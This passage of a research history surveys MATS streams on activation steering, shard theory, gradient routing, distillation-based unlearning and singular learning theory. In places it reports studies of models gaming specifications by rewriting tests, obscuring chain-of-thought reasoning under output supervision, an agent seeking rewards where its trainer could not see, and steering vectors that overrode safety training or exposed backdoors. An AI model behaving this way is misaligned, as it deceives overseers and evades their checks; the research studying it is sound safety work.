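Averaging still requires a researcher to decide in advance which behavior to look for. In the winter of 2023–24, Andrew Mack developed a method in Turner's stream that removes this requirement. It starts from a single prompt and uses optimization to find perturbation vectors for an early layer that change the later activations as much as possible. The researcher then applies each vector and reads the output to see how the model's behavior changes.

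Some of Mack's vectors overrode a model's safety training. Others brought out backdoors, which are behaviors that someone has trained into a model to appear only on a particular cue. This could matter a great deal for safety testing, because an evaluator can't write contrasting prompts for a behavior nobody suspects. *Team Shard*, the stream's current MATS listing, states only that unsupervised discovery of model behaviors "may now be possible".

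Turner's stream published a successor, deep causal transcoding, in December 2024. The method trains a small network to predict how an edit at one layer will affect activations ten or more layers later. The network's input weights then serve as steering vectors, and researchers can remove the directions given by its output weights to change behavior in predictable ways.

### Where the idea came from

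Turner says he gave up theoretical work at the end of 2022 because AI was moving quickly and he was tired of arguing about his ideas online. He recalls that Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, advised him to do something that people don't know how to do and, when they ask how, to credit shard theory. Steering vectors came next. Soon after the maze results, Turner wrote that he would not have tried the project or its interventions without shard theory, but that he had not yet worked out carefully how much credit it deserved. The MATS listing says more firmly that the theory "helped unlock" steering vectors.

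The listing recruits fellows for Turner's own stream, so it isn't independent evidence, and Critch's advice gave Turner a reason to look for a connection. Still, it's plausible that the theory led him to the maze experiments. Someone who expects a network to contain several partly separate goals has more reason to look for one and try to switch it off than someone who expects a single objective.

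The subtraction has a different history. Turner has said that other researchers' work on a "truth vector" inspired the cheese vector. Nishant Subramani and colleagues had introduced the term "steering vector" in 2022, before the maze project. According to Turner and colleagues, Subramani's team used gradient descent to find, for each sentence, a vector that would make an unchanged language model produce that sentence almost perfectly. They also used differences between such vectors to alter a sentence's style. Image researchers had been adding a "smile vector" to generated faces since 2016.

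Activation addition was new in that it needed no optimization. Subramani's team had to run a search for every vector, while Turner's team needed only two prompts and a subtraction. This was a considerable practical improvement because it let a researcher test an idea in minutes, but the method doesn't depend on any view about how goals form.

Kenneth Li and colleagues released a similar method, inference-time intervention, in June 2023, a few weeks after the GPT-2 results. Turner and colleagues accept that Li's team developed it independently. Li's team trained linear probes (simple classifiers) to find the attention heads whose activations differ most between true and false statements. As the model generated text, they shifted those activations in the direction associated with true statements. The method needs dozens of examples, while activation addition can work with two, and the team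 applied it only to truthfulness.

Andy Zou and colleagues introduced representation engineering later in 2023, but it is weaker evidence of an independent origin. It offers more ways to find vectors and edit activations, but Turner and colleagues note that it followed their own work.

Given Li's work, researchers would very likely have been steering language models with simple vectors in 2023 even without shard theory. The theory probably led to Turner's version, which was easier to use. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a follow-up to the maze study, credits the maze work with leading to the discovery that steering works in language models. That is a fair history of one team, but it leaves out everyone who discovered this another way.

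### Is steering evidence for shards?

Hiding the cheese would stop the mouse from going to it even if cheese were its only goal, so the cheese vector's success doesn't show whether the mouse has one goal or several. Turner's team described the eleven channels as parts of a drive to seek cheese, but the channels may only hold information about where the cheese is, which an agent with any goal involving cheese would need. The patterns in when the mouse chose the cheese are better evidence for shards than the team's results from editing activations.

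GPT-2-XL is an even harder case because it learned by predicting text, without rewards, and the theory's original account of how shards form depends on reward. Turner counts predictive training as within the theory's scope, but he has also written that the theory fits chatbots less naturally than agents, and that it's less obvious what a chatbot's shards would be. A vector that makes a model write about weddings changes the topic rather than a goal.

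Steering only requires a model to represent concepts as directions in its activations, an idea researchers call the linear representation hypothesis. Two prompts that differ in a concept will then produce activations that differ along that concept's direction, and adding the difference to the model's activations will make the concept more prominent. A model could represent concepts this way whether it has many goals, one goal or none.

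There is good evidence for such directions in cases unrelated to goals. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in two small Gemma 2 models from Google. For each concept, they averaged the activations for text that contained it, subtracted the average for text that didn't, and used the resulting direction to detect the concept in new text. This method scored 0.942, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Asking a language model whether the concept was present scored about the same (0.929).

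The linear picture is incomplete. The Pond lists a July 2024 post from Turner's stream that reports more than 800 steering vectors, all at right angles to one another, that each produce code. If "write code" were a single direction, a vector at right angles to it shouldn't have the same effect.

Researchers have since used mazes again to test shard theory more directly. *Exploring Shard-like Behavior* calls the mechanistic definition of a shard an open question. It hypothesizes that cheese influences the mouse only within a certain area around the cheese, and tests this by comparing empty mazes with mazes that have cheese in selected places.

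*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* examines a network with several items to collect. It reports that the network selects among them by spatial gating, without developing specialized channels. Strongly negative activations mark the regions of interest and become much more positive as the mouse collects the items. Turner expects goals to consist of circuits that someone can manipulate separately, which would make specialized channels the more natural finding. The result comes from one kind of network in one kind of environment, so it counts only a little against him. The MATS listing still offers formalizing shard theory as a project for fellows, and until someone does so, it will be hard to say what result would refute the theory.

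### How well does steering work?

Turner and colleagues hoped that steering would bring out abilities that no prompt could. They imagined a model that had learned to imitate eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians. It might have every ability needed to write eloquent mathematics, but because its training data contained no examples, perhaps no prompt would produce any. Adding vectors might activate its eloquence and its mathematical ability at once.

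Turner later tested a practical version of this idea at Google DeepMind, where he and Mark Kurzeja tried to steer Gemini toward higher benchmark scores but got a negative result.

AxBench, the benchmark from Wu and colleagues, compared steering with the ordinary alternatives. In its main steering test, a model answered everyday instructions while a method pushed it toward one of the 500 concepts. A language model then rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether the concept was present, whether the answer followed the instruction and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

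3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

An answer with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and one that fails completely on any rating scores 0. This scoring suits steering because it's easy to force a concept into the text by ruining the rest of it.

Prompting, in which a language model wrote an instruction to include the concept, averaged 0.894. The best form of finetuning scored 0.741, and the difference of averages, which is very close to contrastive activation addition, scored 0.239. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each concept, chose the best on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half, so a poorly chosen strength doesn't explain the gap. Prompting's score rose from about 0.71 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger one, while the difference of averages stayed at about 0.24.

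The same directions had detected the concepts well. Finding a concept's direction is apparently much easier than pushing a model along it without side effects. Wu and colleagues found that with every steering method, a stronger push made the model worse at following instructions. They also introduced a method that learns one vector for both detection and steering, and it scored 0.543. A better vector helps, but this one needed training, which activation addition was designed to avoid.

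AxBench isn't a complete test of what the fellows built. Its concepts came from automatically generated labels, which often describe particular words, while Panickssery's vectors targeted broader behaviors such as making up facts. AxBench also used Gemma 2, which is small and old by the standards of 2026. But earlier evaluations were less demanding. Wu and colleagues cite two 2024 critiques, by Pres and colleagues and Braun and colleagues, which found that existing benchmarks covered only a few steering methods at a very small scale.

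On this evidence, prompting is the better choice for someone who only wants a model to mention a bridge or adopt a friendlier tone. Steering makes more sense when a prompt isn't enough, for instance when a researcher wants to know what a model would do if its safety training failed, or doesn't know which hidden behavior to ask about. Steering is also still easy to try. IBM's *Activation Addition (ActAdd)* documents a ready-made version in the company's steering toolkit, which takes a positive prompt, a negative prompt and a coefficient, typically between 1 and 15.

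## Did the shard theory team's later projects still test the theory?

Mostly they didn't. After steering GPT-2-XL in May 2023, Turner's fellows turned to methods for controlling what a network learns, and the success of most of these methods doesn't depend on whether shard theory is true. Turner's website, The Pond, lists 12 posts about his MATS work up to November 2025. Only the first four, from the spring of 2023, are tagged "shard theory". Tags are weak evidence, since a theory can influence a project that isn't about it. The strongest case for such influence is gradient routing, from 2024.

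### Gradient routing

Normally, every piece of training data can change every part of a network. Backpropagation, the standard training procedure, computes a gradient for each parameter. The gradient is how much the network's error would change if that parameter changed slightly. An optimizer then adjusts all the parameters together. What the network learns about viruses, for example, can end up spread across it and mixed with everything else it learns.

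Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed deciding in advance which parts of the network each piece of data may change. They multiply the gradients by a mask that depends on the data:

g(v) = Σ α(v,u) · g(u) · ∂u/∂v

Here v is a unit in the network, and the sum runs over the units u that receive its output. The term g is the modified gradient of the error with respect to a unit's output, and α is the mask's value for that connection and data point. If every α is 1, this is ordinary backpropagation. If an α is 0, no gradient passes back along that connection. The mask does not affect the network's output, which still depends on all parts of the network.

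Suppose a layer has two units, A and B, and a sentence about trees produces gradients of 0.4 for A and −0.2 for B. A mask of 1 for A and 0 for B turns these into 0.4 and 0. The weights that feed A change, and those that feed only B stay the same, even though B helped make the prediction. After many such sentences, most of what the network has learned from them about trees should be in A.

The four main contributors were MATS fellows in the summer of 2024, mentored by Turner. They first tried the method on an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, in this case compressing handwritten digits into 32 numbers. They let the digits 0 to 4 update only the first half of these numbers and the digits 5 to 9 only the second half, and added a penalty that discouraged the network from using more of the 32 numbers than it needed. A separate decoder, trained on the second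 half alone, could reconstruct 5 to 9 but produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. This result is notable because an ordinary autoencoder trained on one group of digits can reconstruct the other group well.

They also trained a language model with 303 million parameters. Wherever the next token was "California", they let the training update only one of the numbers that its middle layers pass to one another. After training, the tokens most closely associated with that number included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the team hadn't restricted the updates for those tokens. Adding a single value to that number made the model write about California. Turner's fellows had to find a direction in a finished model in their earlier steering work, but here they chose its location before training.

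Cloud and colleagues call this spread to related data "absorption". They suggest that features in the chosen region also help the network predict similar, unrouted data. That reduces the error on this data, so training is less likely to produce the same features elsewhere in the network. If this is right, a developer could remove a dangerous capability without finding every document that teaches it.

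To test this, they trained a small model on children's stories and tried to make it forget the fifth of them that were about trees and forests. They added extra units to the network, routed selected tokens from the tree stories to those units, deleted the units after training and briefly repaired the model. The usual method is to filter out the labeled stories and train again from scratch. When some tree stories had no label, gradient routing removed more of the capability than filtering did, even after retraining on 64 tree stories. When all of them were labeled, filtering was more robust. Routing also made the model worse at other stories, more so as the team routed more data.

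The largest model in the study had 0.7 billion parameters. The team routed 20 biology terms, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 units in each of the first eight layers, and then deleted those units. They repaired the model by training it on general web text, and then retrained it on two examples of hazardous biology. Its loss, a measure of prediction error, was still 0.182 above its original level on hazardous biology, compared with 0.032 on general text. Excluding the 20 terms from the measurement lowered the 0.182 only to 0.171, so the model had lost more than some vocabulary. But before the repair, the deletion had raised the loss by 1.687 on hazardous biology and 1.939 on general text, so most of the initial effect was general damage. The effect that remained after the repair was fairly small.

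Later researchers have extended the method. In 2025, Igor Shilov and colleagues developed a version that still works when 40% to 50% of the labels for unwanted data are missing. An independent researcher then tried to replace these labels with a steering vector meant to identify cheating solutions to programming problems. The vector wasn't accurate enough to use for routing, but using it to set up two removable add-ons before training worked better and cut cheating by about 63%.

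### An agent with two shards

Cloud and colleagues also trained an agent to move around a five-by-five grid that contained a diamond and a ghost. They wanted it to go to the diamond, but the trainer could see which one it reached in only some episodes. The agent could tell which squares the trainer could see. In one comparison, they penalized an agent for reaching a ghost that the trainer could see and rewarded it for reaching anything else. It learned to avoid those ghosts and to go to nearby ghosts that the trainer couldn't see.

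The routed agent had two modules and a gate that combined their outputs. When the trainer saw the agent reach the diamond, it updated only the diamond module, and when it saw the agent reach the ghost, it updated only the ghost module. In all other episodes, the whole network learned as usual. After training, the team used the diamond module alone. With 5% of squares overseen, it did about as well as the comparison methods did with six times as much oversight.

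Of the later projects, the work on gradient routing came closest to the theory. In a short talk about it, *Gradient Routing*, Turner (2024) described the result as a network with "two shards". The routed agent has separate drives that researchers can manipulate, but only because the team gave it two modules and trained a gate to decide when to use each. According to the theory, such drives form in ordinary training, without anyone separating them.

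The comparison agent developed its context-dependent behavior without any such help. But its reward function also favored that behavior, since it rewarded the agent for reaching any ghost the trainer couldn't see. An agent that simply maximized reward would have learned the same behavior. Unlike the straight-line result in the maze, this experiment gives no reason to prefer shard theory over the older view.

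The theory could still have suggested the method. If reward only strengthens circuits, as Turner argues, then it matters which circuits the training strengthens, and gradient routing lets the trainer choose. But Cloud and colleagues don't mention shard theory in their main text. They argue that developers may not need to understand a whole network if they can control the parts that matter for safety, and they compare their method with a long line of work on modular networks. They also credit Edmund Mills, who had programmed ways to control how a network represents digits before gradient routing existed. The only theory of Turner's that they cite is his older work on power-seeking, which they use to suggest why a network's capabilities might be hard to separate.

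The method's practical limits are clearer than its origins. It is sensitive to the choice of data, region and mask values, and the language experiments routed individual tokens without regard to their context. The agent experiment also works only if the agent still behaves sensibly after losing a module. This was easy on a small grid but may be much harder in a large model, where unwanted and useful behavior could rely on the same computations.

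### Removing a capability by copying the model

The next cohort worked on unlearning, which means removing a capability from a model. Most unlearning methods train the model until it performs badly on the unwanted task. But an attacker with access to the model's weights can usually restore the capability with a little further training on that task.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, first tested whether training a model to behave as if it had never learned a capability would remove that capability. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second model on the English alone. To remove the first model's Korean, they trained it to imitate the second model's outputs until the two were almost indistinguishable in both languages. When they retrained both on Korean for up to 500 steps, the imitator relearned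 it much faster. A new, randomly initialized network trained to imitate the same outputs relearned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

The two imitators behaved alike but started from different weights. Training the first one to suppress its Korean apparently left much of that ability in place, while the new network had no such ability to suppress. The team found the same pattern in arithmetic, where it tried to keep addition and subtraction and remove multiplication and division.

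In practice, a developer doesn't have a perfect model to imitate, so Lee and colleagues took a model trained on both languages, applied an existing unlearning method to it, and trained a new network on its outputs. This kind of copying is called distillation, and companies already use it to make cheaper models. It made the unlearning harder to reverse for all three unlearning methods they tried, and in some cases the copy was nearly as robust as a model never trained on the unwanted data. The copy was less robust when the original unlearning was poor. One method left the model with 62% accuracy on the arithmetic it was supposed to keep, compared with 80% for a better method, and distillation improved its robustness less.

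Training a new network is expensive, so the team also tried damaging the existing one and then repairing it. They call this UNDO. It replaces each weight of the model that has been through unlearning with

w′ = (1 − α)w + αβn

where w is the old weight and n is random noise. α sets how much of the old weight to discard, and β sets the scale of the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 2 and noise of 0.5 give 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.83. The damaged network then learns to imitate the undamaged one until it has recovered at least 95% of its performance on the skills to keep, or has gone through the training data once.

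Damaging the model more makes the unlearning more robust but lengthens the repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data, while using 60% to 80% as much computing power and needing labels for only 0.01% of the training data. Under long attacks, it kept more of its effect than two earlier methods designed to resist relearning, which lost much of theirs.

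The results were weaker on a realistic task. The team applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, which has about two billion parameters, to remove knowledge relevant to biological and cyber weapons. This made the knowledge harder to relearn, but the model also scored 4.88% lower on average on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they trained the repaired model too briefly, since they used only 0.015% as much data as its original training. A developer with more data might do better, but this experiment didn't test that.

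None of the predictions or measurements in these experiments came from shard theory, and Lee and colleagues don't mention it in their main text. Turner's team did share the theory's general outlook, that good behavior doesn't reveal what training has left inside a network, as did many other researchers. Earlier studies had already found that models quickly relearn what they were supposed to have lost.

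### Changing the prompt, and supervising only the output

The summer 2025 cohort turned to reward-based training of language models. Ariana Azarbal worked on *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming without Modifying the Specification*. In specification gaming, a model scores well in a way its designers didn't intend, for example by rewriting a test instead of solving the problem. Recontextualization generates a model's responses under one prompt and then trains the model on them under another.

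This has more in common with shard theory than the unlearning work does. In shard theory, drives are most active in situations like those in which training strengthened them, so changing the prompt that accompanies a response in training should change when the model later behaves that way. But anyone who thinks language models learn to associate prompts with responses would expect this too. An experiment that tests shard theory would need a case where the two views lead to different predictions, as Turner's did when he compared straight-line distance with path length in the maze.

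The stream's other study from that period, *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, concerns the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Developers would like to check this reasoning for signs of bad intentions. If they penalize reasoning that looks bad, the model may learn to hide those signs, so a natural precaution is to judge only the final answer. According to the study, even this can make the reasoning less informative. A shard theorist might expect training on answers to affect the reasoning that led to them, but so might a researcher with no interest in shards, because the same network produces both.

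The stream's work in 2026 is harder to identify. MATS (2026) describes the work of the 87 fellows in its winter cohort, including a proposal to use gradient routing to isolate bad behavior and disable it without reducing performance. Another project found that finetuning a few of a model's parameters on limited data can reveal whether the model flatters users or games its rewards. MATS doesn't say which streams these projects came from, but the first shows that fellows were still developing gradient routing more than a year after Turner's team introduced it.

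Turner's own recent research is about making models behave consistently. At Google DeepMind, he and his colleagues trained models to respond to a prompt as they would if it didn't contain an irrelevant cue, such as a hint about which answer the user prefers. One version compares the model's outputs, and another compares its activations. MATS describes his current interest as "training invariants into model behavior". This research, too, develops a method for shaping models rather than testing how their goals form.

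### Has anyone formalized shard theory?

In October 2024, Turner still called the theory "broadly correct" and said it was a productive way to think about language models. He also thought a formal version was possible and hoped to supervise someone working on it. MATS still offers such supervision to fellows in his stream, but the research that Turner and Cloud list on their page for applicants doesn't include any attempt to formalize the theory.

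A formal shard theory would have to define a shard in terms of a network's parts and give rules for when each shard is active and how several shards produce one decision. Critics complain that the theory's supporters spend too much time arguing against the picture of a perfectly rational agent and too little explaining how a collection of shards could become one. That question matters for AI risk because a system with many competing drives might be fairly harmless until it started to plan coherently to satisfy a few of them.

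Cloud and colleagues know where the grid agent's two drives are because they put them there. A fellow with a proposed definition of a shard could therefore check whether it picks out the right modules in that agent before applying it to a network that nobody has divided up. If the definition failed the check, there would be little reason to trust it on the undivided network.

None of the later projects tests what may be the theory's most hopeful claim. Turner argues that an AI system doesn't need perfect values, because even an imperfect mixture of drives will give some weight to human welfare, and stronger good drives will give it more. An experiment could vary the strength of a good drive and measure how much it still influences decisions as the agent becomes more capable. The grid experiment came close to this setup but had a different aim. The team discarded the ghost module instead of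 studying how the two drives compete.

### Good judgment, or a new agenda?

One explanation for the team's later work is that shard theory taught Turner to ask good questions, which would make it useful to him as a mentor even after people stopped testing it. Someone who thinks of training as strengthening circuits will care about where in a network learning happens, and will distrust methods that look only at behavior. Gradient routing and the unlearning work both fit this outlook. The team has also had success. NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, made the unlearning paper a spotlight, a distinction for selected papers.

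The other explanation is that the team outgrew the theory. Turner has said that he got stuck and burned out before getting past its basics. He also felt that theoretical progress was less important while he had no experimental evidence that real systems develop several context-dependent drives. The maze experiment later gave him some of that evidence. If the lack of evidence had been the main obstacle, one might have expected him to return to the theory, but his fellows went on to build methods instead.

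Alex Cloud's role makes the second explanation more convincing. Cloud has a doctorate in statistics and worked on applied reinforcement learning at Riot Games and Amazon before joining Turner's stream as a fellow in 2024. He was the first author of the gradient routing paper, became Turner's co-mentor in the next cohort, and now works at Anthropic. He says he is interested in principled ways to give models an internal structure that makes them safer. Gradient routing fits that description well, and a person could arrive at it from statistics and machine learning alone.

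Cloud also appears to have guided much of the unlearning project. Lee and colleagues list Cloud, but not Turner, among their seven core contributors. Alex Infanger, another of the seven, says he worked closely with Cloud and learned from him how to design, code and run experiments. It's less clear how much time Cloud gives to fellows in general. In one version of their page, Turner and Cloud say they each meet every fellow weekly, while in another they promise only sporadic meetings with Cloud.

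The two explanations are compatible, since shard theory may have shaped Turner's judgment even if it didn't shape Cloud's or the fellows'. But the projects' success alone can't show that it did, because MATS selects able fellows, and mentors with no interest in shard theory have also produced good research. A record of predictions would be better evidence, particularly if the theory led Turner to back projects that other experienced researchers expected to fail. His early forecast about steering language models is one such prediction, but a single success could easily be luck.

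The stream's current recruitment suggests that it prioritizes empirical projects over developing shard theory. MATS says the stream will support any "conceptually motivated empirical ML research" that helps make advanced AI safe, which would cover most of the program's work. Its ideal applicants have a quantitative background, experience with machine-learning projects, strong programming skills and the ability to write a paper. These requirements suit another project like gradient routing. Someone trying to formalize shard theory would probably need more mathematics and philosophy, neither of which is listed.

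## What did mentored projects do for developmental interpretability?

Mentored projects contributed less directly to developmental interpretability than one might expect. Staff at Timaeus, the organization behind most of this research, and their university collaborators did most of the main experiments. The program probably contributed most through Jesse Hoogland, who took part as a fellow and then co-founded Timaeus.

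These experiments are more closely connected to their theory than activation steering was to shard theory, because software can estimate the local learning coefficient (LLC), the central quantity of singular learning theory (SLT), for a trained network.

### What singular learning theory claims

SLT starts from the fact that many settings of a network's parameters can compute the same function. For example, a tiny network might multiply its input by one weight, a, and then by another, b. If the correct output is 6 times the input, then a = 2 and b = 3 works perfectly, and so does a = 1 and b = 6. Any weights on the curve ab = 6 give the same outputs. Large networks have far more ways to change their weights without changing their outputs.

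Classical statistics often measures a model's complexity by counting its parameters, which would give the tiny network a count of 2. But only the product matters, so in effect it has one parameter. The LLC makes this idea exact by measuring how much room there is around a solution. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it using V(ε), the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the solution's own. Leaving aside a logarithmic factor that sometimes appears, as ε gets very small,

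V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

where c is a constant and λ is the LLC.

Suppose the loss is w₁² + w₂². The parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum form a disc of area πε, so λ is 1, and halving ε halves the area. In an ordinary statistical model with d parameters, λ is always d/2. Now suppose the loss is w₁²w₂⁴, which is zero everywhere along both axes. Much more of the area near the center has a loss within ε of the minimum, λ is only 1/4, and halving ε removes about 16% of the area. With λ = 20, halving ε leaves about a millionth of the volume. For the tiny network, λ is 1/2, the same as for an ordinary model with one parameter. A low λ therefore means a simple solution.

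The theory's main result is about how a Bayesian learner trades complexity against fit. Such a learner doesn't settle on one setting of the parameters. It gives every setting a probability, which is higher for settings that fit the data better, so a region of similar settings can gain probability by fitting well or by being large. Sumio Watanabe, who founded SLT, derived a formula for a region's free energy, a score that is lowest for the region the learner favors most. Its leading terms are

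F ≈ nL + λ log n

Here n is the number of training examples, L is the average loss at the best point in the region, and log is the natural logarithm.

Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.10 and λ = 5, while another fits better, with a loss of 0.09, but has λ = 20. With 1,000 examples, the simple solution scores 100 + 34.5 = 134.5 and the complex one 90 + 138.2 = 228.2, so the learner strongly prefers the simple one. With 100,000 examples, the scores are about 10,058 and 9,230, and the preference is reversed. They are equal when

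0.01n = 15 log n

which happens at about n = 14,400. The better fit saves 0.01 on every example, while the penalty for complexity grows only with the logarithm of n. As data accumulates, the learner should therefore move from simple, inaccurate solutions to complex, accurate ones, and each move can be sudden.

But developers train neural networks with gradient descent, which adjusts a single setting of the parameters step by step. Developmental interpretability relies on the hypothesis that something similar to the Bayesian trade-off happens during ordinary training. Zhongtian Chen and colleagues found early support for this in very small autoencoders, which showed sudden transitions under both Bayesian learning and gradient descent.

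### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can directly measure a volume in a space with millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues estimate the LLC by sampling instead:

1. Start at the trained parameters.
2. Take a small step that lowers the loss on a random batch of data, pull the parameters slightly back toward the starting point, and add random noise.
3. Repeat this many times and average the loss along the way.
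4. Subtract the loss at the starting point and multiply by n / log n.

With 10,000 examples, n / log n is about 1,086. If the trained network has a loss of 0.100 and the sampled networks average 0.105, the estimate is 5.4. If they average 0.120, the estimate is 21.7, because small changes to a complex solution increase the loss more.

The best test of this method uses deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add. Mathematicians know the true coefficients for these networks, and Lau and colleagues' estimates matched them closely in networks with up to 100 million parameters. However, deep linear networks can only compute linear functions, and nobody knows the true coefficients for a transformer.

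Lau and colleagues also trained ResNet18, an image classifier, with different learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of momentum. The choices that lowered the estimated LLC also raised accuracy on new images, even though most of the networks reached zero loss on the training data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, describes the LLC in an appendix and mentions that it can distinguish networks with similar training losses.

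If the pull toward the starting point is too weak, the sampler drifts to other solutions, and if it is too strong, the sampler misses part of the region. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), a study that uses the LLC to follow how small networks learn to sort, describes having to set the pull between these extremes. The method also assumes that the trained parameters are at a minimum of the loss. Researchers usually can't check this, and they often apply the estimator in the middle of training, when the assumption is probably false. If the sampler then finds parameters with a lower loss, the estimate can be negative, which is impossible for a true LLC.

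Sampling for the LLC can also be slow, because the sampler needs many passes through the data to converge. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) proposes an alternative measure of local volume that needs only a few samples.

### From fellow to mentor

Hoogland, who has a background in physics, joined MATS in the winter of 2022–23, though not to work on SLT. According to MATS's *Jesse Hoogland*, he was in Evan Hubinger's stream on deceptive AI, where he became interested in how AI systems develop during training. He then helped organize two conferences that led to the developmental interpretability agenda.

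Hoogland and his colleagues began planning Timaeus in June 2023. In its founding announcement, Timaeus reported a $142,000 grant led mainly by four people, including Hubinger and Ryan Kidd of MATS. Hubinger also became an adviser. By the following winter, Hoogland had returned to MATS as a mentor, alongside Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne. Murfet left academia in early 2025 to direct research at Timaeus.

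Within a year, the program had helped Hoogland go from fellow to mentor with his own organization, Timaeus, which two people central to MATS had helped fund. It is hard to say what he would have done without the program, but he calls it the "inflection point" that set him up to become a safety researcher. Timaeus may well have mattered more than most of the individual projects by the cohort's 58 fellows.

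Hoogland and Murfet's call for fellows, MATS's *Developmental Interpretability*, named algebraic geometry and statistical physics as natural backgrounds but didn't require them. It prioritized software developers who could get machine-learning experiments "up and running quickly on their own". Applicants spent 10 hours on a small open problem, starting from example code, and didn't need to know any singular learning theory. This was a sensible way to divide the work, since Murfet could supply the mathematics and a fellow would have struggled to learn it in a few months. It also meant few fellows could tell whether a surprising result came from a problem with the theory or with the sampler.

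The stream later raised its requirements. MATS's *Dan Murfet, Jesse Hoogland* lists research experience, usually shown by publications, as a requirement and describes theoretical as well as empirical projects. For example, a fellow could try to prove that a sampling method converges. Such a proof would address the weakness shared by all the experiments. The mentors suggest several projects, and most fellows work in a team with two to four others.

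### Does the coefficient change when a network learns something new?

If the Bayesian picture applies to ordinary training, the LLC should change when a network moves from one way of solving its task to another. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for this in two small transformers, a language model with about 3 million parameters and a model with about 50,000 that learned to do linear regression from examples in its prompt. They estimated the LLC throughout training, marked a stage boundary wherever the curve leveled off, and then looked for changes in each network's behavior and structure that matched the stages.

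Both networks went through five stages. In the first 900 steps, the language model learned which token tends to follow which. By step 6,500 it had learned common sequences of three or four tokens. Over the next two stages, up to step 17,000, it formed an induction circuit, a group of attention heads that continues patterns from earlier in the text. If "Ada Lovelace" has appeared once, the circuit helps the model predict "Lovelace" after the next "Ada". The team found no significant change in the fifth stage.

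Retraining from different starting points produced similar stages, so the boundaries weren't accidents of one run. But predicting what each stage would contain would have been stronger evidence, because the team had many measurements to choose from and something is likely to be changing in almost any stretch of training. Despite the word "drives" in their title, Hoogland and colleagues leave it to future work to show that changes in the LLC and changes in the network are causally connected.

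They also found that the LLC fell during the language model's third stage and during two late stages of the regression model, which the usual account of learners moving to more complex solutions doesn't predict. In the regression model, many weights in the last normalization layer went to zero at the same time. Changing other weights that act only through these zeroed weights has no effect, so a fall in the LLC makes sense. The model continued to improve on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. The free energy formula allows λ to fall, since a smaller λ lowers the score if the loss stays the same. Hoogland and colleagues describe a full explanation as an open problem.

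### One attention head at a time

A single number for a whole network can't show which part is changing. In a follow-up paper, *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) varied only one attention head's weights during sampling and held all other weights fixed. They also estimated the coefficient on other kinds of data, such as computer code. They called both versions refined LLCs and applied them to the same kind of language model, which has 16 heads.

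The heads' curves were similar early in training and then separated. A clustering algorithm that used only the shapes of these curves put the heads into the same groups as a separate analysis of what they do. In the second layer, heads that follow a simple rule, such as induction or matching brackets, had low coefficients. Those with high coefficients had memorized many multigrams, which are common sequences of tokens that can have gaps. One would expect this if the LLC measures how much information it takes to describe a head.

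Wang and colleagues also predicted that the induction heads would have higher coefficients on code than on general text, because programmers constantly repeat names and syntax, and that heads that had memorized phrases rare in code would have lower ones. Both predictions were correct. The two induction heads had nearly equal coefficients on general text, but one had a much higher coefficient on code, which suggested that it had specialized in patterns common there. When the team disabled each head in turn, the examples where the model's performance dropped most without this specialized head contained more punctuation and syntax.

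To see where the model stored simple multigrams, Wang and colleagues estimated the refined LLCs of its heads on text from a smaller, one-layer model. The refined LLCs unexpectedly fell for first-layer heads that seemed to be memorizing multigrams throughout training. The team suspected that these heads were shifting from storing simple multigrams to supporting the second layer on harder ones. They tested this by interfering with the signals between the heads, and found a previously undescribed circuit in which a second-layer head had come to rely on the first layer to close nested brackets.

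The team expects heads with higher estimates to have higher true coefficients, but can't guarantee that any particular estimate is accurate.

### Testing the trade-off

Neither of these studies tests whether a network gives up a simple solution for a complex one when the formula predicts it should. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing this. In its task, each prompt contains input-output pairs. Each output is a weighted sum of the eight numbers in the input, plus noise, and the network has to work out the weights from the earlier pairs.

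During training, the regression weights always come from a fixed list. A network can either memorize the list and identify which entry applies, or use ridge regression, a standard method that also works for weights outside the list but is slightly less accurate for those on it. Earlier researchers had noticed that with lists of medium length, transformers first approach ridge regression and later shift to memorization.

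Carroll and colleagues explained this with the free energy formula. Memorizing a longer list should take a more complex solution, and it should also bring less benefit, because a long list of random weights covers the possibilities fairly well. This gives three cases:

- With a short list, memorization is both simpler and more accurate, so the network should go straight to it.
- With a medium list, ridge regression is simpler but less accurate. It should come first and then give way, like the solution with λ = 5 in the earlier example.
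- With a very long list, memorization is only slightly more accurate and much more complex, so the network should still be using ridge regression when training ends.

They trained transformers with 2.65 million parameters on lists of 1 to 32,768 entries. With up to 128 entries, the finished networks behaved as if they had memorized the list, and with 362 or more they used ridge regression. With 16 to 128 entries, the networks approached ridge regression temporarily during training. The estimated LLC of the memorizing networks rose with the length of the list, and passed that of ridge regression at around the length where this temporary approach first appeared.

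This is the best evidence so far that the theory's trade-off applies to ordinary training. The team measured both loss and complexity, and either measurement could have contradicted the theory. But the behavior was already known, and the formula predicted only its general pattern, not the step at which a network would switch.

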